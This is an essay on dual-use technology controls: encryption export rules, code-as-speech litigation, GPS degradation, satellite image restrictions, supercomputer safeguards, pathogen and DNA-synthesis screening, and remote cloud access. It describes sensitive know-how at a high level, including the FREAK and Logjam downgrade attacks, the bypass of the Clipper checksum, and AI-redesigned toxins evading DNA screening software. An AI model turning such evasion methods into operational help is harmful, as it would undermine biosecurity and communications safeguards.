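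Encryption under the 40-bit limit therefore protected foreign customers' secrets from their neighbours but not from the NSA. Netscape offered a 128-bit version of its web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Lotus compromised in 1996 with its Notes software. The export version used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 bits of each key, so the agency had only 40 bits to search.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

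In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. US customs officials began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped it three years later without charging him.

Meanwhile his supporters had found a legal way to export the program. The rules did not cover books, so in 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code, the text its programmers had written. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them. Officials had anticipated this and, as Fletcher notes, had reserved a right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

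The Clinton administration had also tried to make strong encryption acceptable to the NSA and the police. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had a permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority could collect the two halves, decrypt the call's key and listen.

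A 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from replacing that block with a fake. But 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that it took less than an hour to find a fake block that passed the check. A caller could use the government's strong cipher without letting the government decrypt the call. Few people bought Clipper phones, since foreign customers had no reason to want a device whose keys the US government held.

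The United States loosened its export rules for encryption in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger products to banks and some other industries. From January 2000 companies could export most commercial encryption, whatever its key length, after a single technical review. Anyone could post source code online after sending the government a copy or the web address. By then foreign firms were selling strong encryption and online shops depended on it.

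The controls failed completely against PGP, but they influenced companies, which had sales to lose and could not ignore the law. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, so the NSA probably gained several years of easier access to ordinary traffic, although determined users already had stronger encryption.

### The bill in 2015

Export rules also weakened the step in which a browser and a website agree on a secret key. This step uses public-key encryption, and the export versions limited its keys to 512 bits. Comparing 512 bits with 40 overstates the strength of these keys, because an attacker doesn't have to try every one. With one common type of public-key encryption, the attacker can instead split a large number into its two prime factors, which is far quicker than searching 2^512 possibilities. After 2000, many website operators left the export setting on in case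 an old browser needed it.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers, including Apple's Safari, accept it even though they had not requested it. The researchers could factor such a key in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing time. Many sites kept the same key for days or longer, so factoring it once exposed many connections. At first, more than a third of the encrypted sites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the NSA's public website.

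Two months later another team announced Logjam, which used a similar trick against Diffie–Hellman, a different method of agreeing on keys. This time the flaw was in the web's encryption protocol itself. Most of the vulnerable sites shared one 512-bit prime number. After a week of preparatory calculation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. The attack worked against 7 per cent of the million most popular websites.

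Software makers fixed both flaws within weeks, and there is little public evidence that criminals had used them. But the exposed sites served Americans as well as foreigners, so a restriction meant to weaken other countries' communications was still weakening American ones 15 years after the government had largely given it up.

### Is code speech?

Three Americans challenged the encryption rules under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, and it said the book needed no licence. He then asked about a diskette containing the source code printed in Part Five. The department ruled that the diskette was a "defense article".

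In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), trial judge Richey called the dispute a "political question" for Congress and the president. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belong on the munitions list. Richey did consider the constitutional claim, but found that the rule was neutral about content and passed a test from a 1968 case about burning draft cards. The test lets the government restrict conduct that also carries a message if it has a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricts no more than necessary. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the Commerce Department had taken over the rules, and no appeals court ever decided whether Karn was right.

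Daniel Bernstein got further. As a graduate student he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he meant partly as a political statement. The government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption from a hash function. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, his instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

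In May 1999 an appeals court in California ruled two to one for Bernstein. Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs, and that the government was making them get permission before publishing. Officials could refuse whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline once they referred an application to the president, and the applicant could not challenge the final decision in court. The court held that these defects made the scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint.

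The government replied that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine directly. Fletcher answered that a computer can't run source code until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the 0s and 1s that the machine executes. She also thought the argument went too far, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and speech would still be protected. Thomas Nelson, who dissented, called encryption code a building tool and thought that most people wanted to use it, not discuss it.

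In September the court's chief judge, Hug (1999), withdrew the ruling in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the dispute became moot, as Krause (2026) explains in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. People still cite *Bernstein* as the case that established code as speech, but courts don't have to follow the withdrawn ruling.

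The decision that still stands came from a case in Ohio, where the law professor Peter Junger wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley*, Boyce Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians use a score that most people cannot read.

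This protection is limited. Under Martin's approach, a court considers what the code does when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it, and national security can be a good enough reason. Martin did not decide whether the encryption rules met this standard. The Commerce Department had just relaxed them, so the case went back to the lower court. Krause recounts that in 2001 another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs could be speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted the code's ability to unlock the discs.

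### Gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, raised the same question about a physical weapon. In May 2013 it posted files for 3D printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to remove them under the arms export rules, but people had already downloaded more than 100,000 copies.

The company sued. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The judges compared the harm each side might suffer in the meantime and left the speech question open, so Popular Science's headline, *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules*, was wrong. In 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to allow publication, but New Jersey ordered the company to stop supplying the files to the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital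 instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts.

For a few months the company mailed the files on USB drives. Since 2020 it has distributed them online again, while screening out foreigners and unlicensed people in New Jersey. The state law has therefore changed how the original publisher behaves, but it can do much less about existing copies. The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that millions of downloads followed the earlier releases.

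In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge. Krause held that "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment. To decide whether particular code is covered, a court has to consider its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. Krause rejected Martin's comparison with a musical score because a score can't carry out a task just because someone has written it. She added, using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank is not speech, even though it may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery.

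Krause did not decide whether the gun files are speech, because the complaint listed file types without explaining what each one did and the company had turned down a chance to add the details. Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, calls the outcome a significant victory for the state. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) sees some benefit for technology companies too, because the court accepted that some code is protected.

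Blackman and Flores argue that the disagreement with *Junger* is about which question to ask first. Martin counts code as speech if it communicates, then asks whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. Krause first requires the publisher to prove that the code expresses something. This difference could decide many cases, because a government that wins at the first stage never has to justify its rule.

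The company asked the Supreme Court to take the case in August 2026. According to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, which the state filed on 25 November. At the start of December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

### The bird flu papers

A scientific paper can be dangerous even if it contains no code. In 2011 two laboratories with US government funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted its results to *Nature*.

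In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not force anyone to follow its advice. *Science* said its decision would depend on whether the government could arrange for scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details. Some of the information was already circulating, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September and other scientists had read the manuscripts.

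The board changed its mind in March 2012, after seeing revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members had learned that Fouchier's virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, and that laboratories monitoring bird flu could use the list of mutations to look for dangerous strains. Officials had also struggled to set up a system for sharing the details only with approved recipients, partly because export controls exempt information that is open to everyone but may apply to the same information when access is restricted.

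The Dutch government could do more than advise. It told Fouchier that sending his revised manuscript to the American journal would be an export under the European Union's dual-use rules. Fouchier thought an exemption for basic scientific research covered his work, but he applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

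Fouchier's employer challenged the licence requirement afterwards. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, reasoning that the research had a practical aim and so was not purely basic. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether the research needed a licence. The government never refused permission, so the case shows that an export law can delay a manuscript, but not whether it can keep the findings secret for long.

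### Intrusion software

The next attempt aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their control lists. They defined it as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The licence requirement covered the technology for developing intrusion software and the systems used to create, deliver or operate it, but not the software itself.

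Security researchers recognised their own work in this description. A researcher in Boston might find a flaw in a German company's software and write a short program to prove that attackers could exploit it. The program defeats a protection and makes the software run instructions supplied from outside. Explaining to the German company how the program works could amount to exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The same problem could arise when a security firm shares a sample attack with its foreign employees, or when a bank hires a company abroad to test its defences by breaking in.

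When BIS proposed American rules in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. BIS had said that published research would stay exempt, but this created a perverse incentive, because a researcher could describe a flaw to the whole world, including criminals, more easily than to the one company able to fix it.

BIS withdrew its draft, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software control to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and added an exception for most legitimate security work.

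In July 2015, hackers broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company of the kind the control was meant for, and put about 400 gigabytes of its files online, including source code. Criminals were using attacks from the leak within days. Italy could still restrict what the company sold, and it revoked the company's general export licence in 2016, but by then anyone could download the leaked tools for free.

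### Published information and open model weights

American export law largely accepts this limit. The EAR do not apply to most "published" technology and software, meaning technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. A library book, an open conference talk and a public web page all qualify. So does a manuscript that an author sends to a journal intending to publish it. The Dutch government required a licence for that step.

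The exclusion depends on whether the information is public, and generally not on how dangerous it is. A company may need a licence to email an unpublished design to one engineer in Shanghai, but not to publish it for anyone to read. This makes some sense, because requiring a licence for information that anyone can download would burden honest people without stopping anyone else. Classified information and contractual secrets are protected separately, so the exclusion does not allow people to publish whatever they hold.

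The US government has made exceptions to the exclusion for published material. In the 1990s it denied the exclusion to encryption software, as Fletcher points out, and some published encryption code still requires a notice to the authorities. Since 2020 the EAR have also applied to gun files on the internet if they are ready to feed into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, although a drawing of the same part in a magazine remains exempt.

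For AI, the exclusion means that a developer who posts model weights for anyone to download and pass on does not need an export licence, even if people in China download them. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted published weights and, applying the idea of foreign availability, the weights of unpublished models less capable than the best published one.

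Licence terms can make it less clear whether a model's weights count as published. Many developers forbid certain uses, and Meta's licence for its Llama models required the largest technology companies to ask for permission. Such weights probably still count as published, because these terms limit how people use the file, not whether they can share it. A developer who gave the weights only to approved applicants, and forbade them to share copies, would have a weaker claim to the exclusion.

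BIS could try to write an exception for powerful models, as it did for gun files. A court that followed Krause might well treat weights as functional, since nobody can read them as text and they are mainly used to run a model. A developer would answer that researchers study weights and share them to explain their findings, much as Bernstein's colleagues shared code. The developer could also raise Fletcher's objections to the licensing procedure again, because ECRA still shields most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

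Even if an exception of this kind survived in court, it would be effective mainly before a model's release. BIS could forbid an American company to post new weights, or order it to remove old ones from its website, but copies would remain on other people's computers and foreign developers could keep publishing substitutes.

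## Can a government limit what a technology does for some users and not others?

A government can let everyone use a technology but give some users less of it, as long as they depend on a supplier, such as a satellite operator. AI companies now do much the same with their models. This doesn't work with a published file, because everyone who downloads it gets the same file. The United States has set such limits on navigation signals, satellite images and supercomputers, and many governments set them on dangerous biological materials. The limits have tended to last only while the supplier kept control after the sale and no rival offered anything as good.

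### GPS accuracy

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver calculates its position by comparing signals from at least four of them. Until May 2000, the Defense Department deliberately made the public signal less accurate, a policy it called Selective Availability. The satellites varied the timing of their signals and could broadcast inaccurate orbital data. Military receivers had a security module that removed both errors.

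According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the policy of degrading the public GPS signal was meant to limit the accuracy available to an enemy. The Defense Department expected an enemy to use that signal, because getting anything better took effort and skill. About 95 per cent of the time, the military signal was accurate to within 21 metres and the degraded public signal to within 100 metres. Without the degradation, the public signal would have been accurate to 30 metres or better.

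Users needed little to get around Selective Availability, the error deliberately added to the civilian GPS signal. In a method called differential correction, someone puts a receiver at a spot whose exact position they know. The receiver compares that position with the one it calculates from the satellite signals and broadcasts the difference to nearby receivers, which have almost the same error. This gave users accuracy to within about a metre, better than the military signal alone. Selective Availability made the method harder only by changing the error quickly, so that stations had to send new corrections often. Without Selective Availability, the main remaining error came from the satellites' clocks and grew by about 0.00015 metres a second, so a correction would have stayed accurate to within 20 centimetres for 22 minutes.

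By 1995 companies were selling corrections for the degraded GPS signal in most populated parts of the world. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were building their own correction networks, so one part of the government was paying to undo what another part was doing. Russia's navigation satellites, GLONASS, did not degrade their public signal. The National Research Council concluded that the US policy of degrading the signal would "ultimately fail" and recommended ending it immediately. It thought the armed forces should instead jam the public signal around a battlefield, which would also stop an enemy from using corrections.

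The policy had already hampered American soldiers. According to the National Research Council, the armed forces had too few military receivers for the Gulf War and bought more than 10,000 that used the public signal. The Defense Department switched off the degradation of that signal from August 1990 to July 1991, according to Spirent, a maker of test equipment.

President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, for good at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he said that, according to threat assessments, the change would do minimal harm to national security, and that the military had shown it could deny the signal in a particular region. At a monitoring station in Kentucky, 95 per cent of position readings fell within 45.0 metres on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on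 3 May, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*, an official history.

The council had hoped that ending the degradation might discourage other countries from building rival systems. Lopez, reporting on a related study in 1995, writes that the degradation added to foreign doubts about relying on GPS. Europe later built Galileo and China built BeiDou anyway. Even without the degradation, the underlying worry remained that the American military could deny the signal.

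### Limits inside the receiver

The United States also limited what GPS receivers could do. Its arms export rules required a State Department licence for receivers that could produce positions above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) and at 1,000 knots (about 514 metres a second) or more. Airliners fly lower and at about half that speed, but long-range ballistic missiles exceed both limits. Manufacturers complied by programming civilian receivers to stop reporting positions when both limits were exceeded. Some made them stop when either limit was exceeded, so the receivers stopped working on scientific balloons that flew high but slowly.

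The U.S. government dropped this category from the arms list in 2014, as Inside GNSS's *U.S. Eases Export Regulations for GPS Receivers* reports. The Commerce Department now controls civilian airborne receivers that work above 600 metres a second, while ordinary receivers can be sold almost anywhere. *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022) traces the speed limit to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among countries that make missile technology.

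The speed limit has lasted longer than the degraded signal, probably because it inconveniences very few people and many supplier countries apply it. But it works only if the buyer doesn't modify the receiver's software. An engineer who can write that software can omit the limit, so the control mainly prevents a missile builder from buying a suitable receiver ready-made.

### Satellite images

A satellite company keeps control of its camera and can decide who gets each image. American companies need a government licence to operate an imaging satellite, and for many years these licences also limited how much detail they could sell. Detail is usually measured by ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car is about two pixels long at 2 metres and about 11 at 0.4 metres.

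Until 2014 the US government generally limited the resolution of American companies' satellite images to 0.5 metres. It then lowered the limit to 0.25 metres. In 2020 it began to set licence conditions by comparing each satellite with its foreign competitors. Satellites whose images were no better than those available from abroad faced the fewest restrictions. In August 2023 officials lifted the remaining resolution limits everywhere except over Israel, according to a satellite executive quoted by Payload.

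Since 1996, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment has barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are "more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources (Brothers, 2020), which officials take to mean foreign ones. They set the resolution limit at 2 metres in 1998 and left it there for 22 years, although foreign cameras kept improving. By 2020, at least a dozen companies in eight countries were offering far sharper images (Michigan Public, 2023). The U.S. Department of Commerce then moved the limit to 0.4 metres, which allows 25 times as many pixels for the same piece of ground. For years before that, the rule had restricted only American images, and customers who wanted more detail could buy from foreign companies such as Airbus.

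The licences also let the government order companies to stop taking or selling images during a crisis, a power known as "shutter control". News organisations considered this a prior restraint, like the injunction in the *Progressive* case. The Radio-Television News Directors Association promised to sue the first time the government used the power, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*.

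When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon avoided that dispute by buying the images. Its mapping agency paid the American company Space Imaging more than $1.9 million for exclusive rights to all images of the region taken by the company's Ikonos satellite. SIGNAL, a military technology magazine, reported that under the contract the company would not "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else. UPI (2001) called the deal "checkbook shutter control" and said that an extension would keep the images from the public until at least 5 January 2002.

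The price was low because the Pentagon had to buy the images of only one satellite. Israeli, French and Indian commercial satellites could not match Ikonos's resolution, and a new American competitor would not deliver images before February, according to Dawn. The Pentagon made no such contract for the Iraq war in 2003. A Space Imaging executive told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that Israel, France, Japan and India had launched high-resolution satellites by then.

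### The Iran war images

The United States tried again in 2026, during its war with Iran. On 4 April the Californian company Planet Labs told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the government's request, as Shakil (2026) reported. According to the company's email, published by the Columbia Journalism Review, the government had asked all satellite image providers to do this "voluntarily". Planet was already delaying images because it was concerned that Iran could use them to target American and allied forces.

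The Wire (2026) reports that Planet applied the new policy retroactively from 9 March and called it a "managed access model". The company would still release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Vantor, another American provider, said the government had not contacted it. Vantor had set its own limits on who could order new images, or buy old ones, of places where American and allied forces were operating.

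Planet had restored its Middle East service by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but by the end of November it was restricting images again. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), citing the New York Times, says that companies complied with the requests because the US government is their main customer. A request from a company's main customer can be almost as effective as an order, and it leaves newspapers with no order to challenge in court.

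Iran had other sources of satellite images. In May the Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged structures or items of equipment across 15 American military sites, using satellite images published by media linked to the Iranian state. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, describes how the Post's reporters checked 109 of the 128 images against pictures from Sentinel-2, a free European satellite service. In September, SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported help from Russia. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the same places.

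The published images prove that Iran could see the bases, but not that it could see them quickly. An image that arrives a day late is still useful for hitting a hangar, but much less useful for hitting a parked aircraft. The European Union accepted this reasoning in July, when its 27 foreign ministers agreed to delay Sentinel images of parts of the region by 24 hours. The decision followed a diplomatic request from the United States in May, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026).

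These delays also harm other users. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reports that Planet's restrictions also cover Gaza and southern Lebanon, where satellite images help people assess damage to civilian areas. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial industry, but such a plan would not restrict Russian or Chinese satellites. The blackout has also given the Gulf states a reason to seek images from suppliers that Washington cannot influence.

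### Supercomputers under guard

A supercomputer is harder to supervise than a satellite because the buyer has physical possession of it. In the 1980s India wanted one from the American company Cray to forecast the monsoon, but American officials feared that Indian scientists would use it for nuclear weapons or that its technology would reach the Soviet Union. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The following October India settled for a weaker model than the two-processor machine it had requested, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported. It was the first sale of such an advanced American computer to a non-Western country.

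The Cray went to a weather centre in New Delhi. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), American security staff guarded it until 1994, and the terms of sale prohibited its use for space and nuclear research. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian press report that scientists were turned away when they asked to use the machine for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles.

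Those scientists had asked openly. A weather scientist running a missile calculation for a colleague would have been much harder to catch. Under the Commerce Department's later standard conditions for supercomputer sales, a monitor could approve each user, inspect programs before they ran and review the usage logs every day. These checks would reveal an unknown user or an unexplained job in the middle of the night. But weather forecasting and missile design both involve simulating how gases flow, so a monitor would have needed to understand the physics to spot a disguised program.

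American officials considered similar checks at home. A declassified record held by the CIA lists options for dealing with citizens of countries under CoCom controls who wanted to use supercomputers at American universities and companies. The government could keep them out through the visa system, allow a few exceptions, or give them "indirect access" while the computer's managers monitored their work.

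Monitoring also requires the buyer to give inspectors access. In October 1995, experts from five U.S. federal agencies voted against selling a Cray supercomputer to Israel's defence ministry because it was going to a secret site. Officials later approved the sale, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

India's attempt to buy a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, collapsed in December 1992 after a two-year argument in Washington over safeguards. Cray had already built the $10 million machine and could not find another buyer. Auerbach reports that India had meanwhile spent about the same sum developing its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. India could use the Param for nuclear work without outside monitoring. It sold for $350,000, and the 14 buyers included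 universities in Canada, Britain and Germany.

Cray's international trade director said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the Param vindicated the policy because India had to make do with a worse machine. The newest Param was supposedly 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. That figure probably overstates the performance of a cluster of small machines, but the Param was good enough for customers who could have bought elsewhere.

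Washington soon gave up much of what it had been defending. In 1994 IBM installed a supercomputer capable of 1.4 billion operations a second at the same institute in Bangalore. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* reports that IBM had upgraded it to 5.8 billion by June 1997, although the institute was known for missile research.

### Registering laboratories and their staff

Governments limit access to dangerous pathogens mainly by person and place. An American laboratory that wants to hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, which inspects it. The FBI must check everyone who will have access. The law bars, among others, people with serious criminal records and citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless those citizens are permanent residents. A registered laboratory may send a sample only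 to another registered laboratory.

Congress built this system after two failures. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier, and Congress then regulated transfers. In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, killing five people, and Congress extended the rules to possession. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for years with permission, but he died before he could be tried. Background checks are poor at detecting such a person, so laboratories with the most dangerous agents must now also watch for warning signs among staff they have already approved.

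In Britain, laboratories must notify the Home Office before they keep or use listed pathogens. Police inspect their security and advise on it, and the Home Secretary can bar a particular person from access. The EU has no common register of this kind. Its worker safety rules require employers to notify national authorities when they first use dangerous biological agents, but security checks on staff vary by country.

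These controls have lasted longer than the limits on supercomputers, partly because inspectors make repeat visits and partly because American companies don't lose export markets under them, so foreign competition puts little pressure on the government to relax them. The main gap is that many listed pathogens also occur in nature, and scientists can now make some viruses from synthetic DNA.

### Screening DNA orders

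A researcher can order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Some companies screen orders by first comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. A vaccine laboratory may then receive DNA that the company would refuse to sell to an unknown buyer.

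In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for screening orders, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes. The US government followed with voluntary guidance a year later. In April 2024 the White House told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from companies that screened. Those companies had to keep records and report suspicious orders to the FBI, among other things, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

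An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that screening requirement, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls the way forward uncertain. Even at its strictest, the rule did not cover people buying with their own money. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require it of every company that sells to American customers and use audits and test orders to check that it works, according to the think tank AEI. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

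Tests give good reason to check how well companies screen orders. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless on their own, but the result suggests that screening was easy to get past. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. Updated software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

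Competition affects DNA screening differently from satellite images. An army that has to rely on a second-rate foreign satellite may be worse off, but someone seeking a dangerous sequence needs only one company that doesn't screen, even a mediocre one. Screening also costs money, so companies that do less of it can charge less. This is a strong argument for requiring screening by law, though an American law cannot bind a foreign company that has no American customers.

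Customers can also buy a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory. The 2024 American framework covered these machines as well as DNA sold by post. The manufacturer can vet the buyer before the sale, but afterwards it receives no DNA orders to screen. To keep screening, it has to build a machine that checks every sequence before making it, with a check that the owner cannot easily disable.

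## Is using a computer in another country an export?

Suppose an engineer in Shanghai wants to know how air will flow over a new wing. She sends the wing's dimensions to a data centre in Malaysia, which runs the calculation on American AI chips and sends back the results. Her employer would have needed a US licence to import those chips, but by renting them it gets the same results while the chips and software stay in Malaysia. American export law applies to transfers of goods, software and technology, so for years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated this kind of remote use as outside its rules.

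### The advisory opinions

BIS explained its position in advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions about the rules. In January 2009 it considered firms that sell time on their computers over a network. The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, and a firm that only rents out computing capacity sends its customer none of these, so BIS concluded that the service itself was not subject to the rules. If the results are controlled technology, such as a missile design, the customer is the exporter, because the customer produced them and decides where they go.

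In January 2011 BIS applied this reasoning to the providers' own staff. It said a provider did not need a deemed export licence for foreign administrators who might see customers' controlled files while maintaining its servers, because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data.

BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. According to the alert, BIS also found no export when foreigners used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A company could therefore let someone in Shanghai use a program this way without a licence, even if sending them the program would have required one.

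This was a natural reading of rules about transfers, and a practical one, because American cloud companies could hardly have sold their services abroad if every login had been an export. The gap it left in the controls also mattered less in 2009, when few customers could rent anything like a supercomputer. By the early 2020s, customers could rent thousands of advanced AI chips at once, which is what a company needs to train a large model. Other rules still barred Americans from knowingly helping foreign nuclear or missile programmes, but an ordinary Chinese AI company was free to rent these chips.

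### Attempts to close the gap

As a first step, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers whose work could produce a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. The department relied on emergency powers over foreign threats, so it did not have to show that renting a computer was an export. But the proposal did not cover a Malaysian company renting out its own chips, and it had not been finalized when the Biden administration left office a year later.

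The AI Diffusion Rule, which that administration issued in its last days, went much further. Its worldwide licensing system had exceptions for close allies and ceilings for most other countries. Buyers using one of the exceptions had to certify that they would not get around the rule by renting out access, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment if orders totalled more than 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 16,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would make it hard for rivals to "use smuggling and remote access" to evade the controls (Fortune, 2025).

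The rule controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. About 16,000 H200 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need six months to do that many. The control also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad with American chips. Controlling weights was a clever way to deal with remote use, because a company that rents chips to train a model usually wants to take the weights home, and a file of weights can be exported.

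*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the rule could encourage the rise of a rival set of AI technologies led by China. It cited countries such as Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026 and whose AI plans depended on getting more computing power. Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

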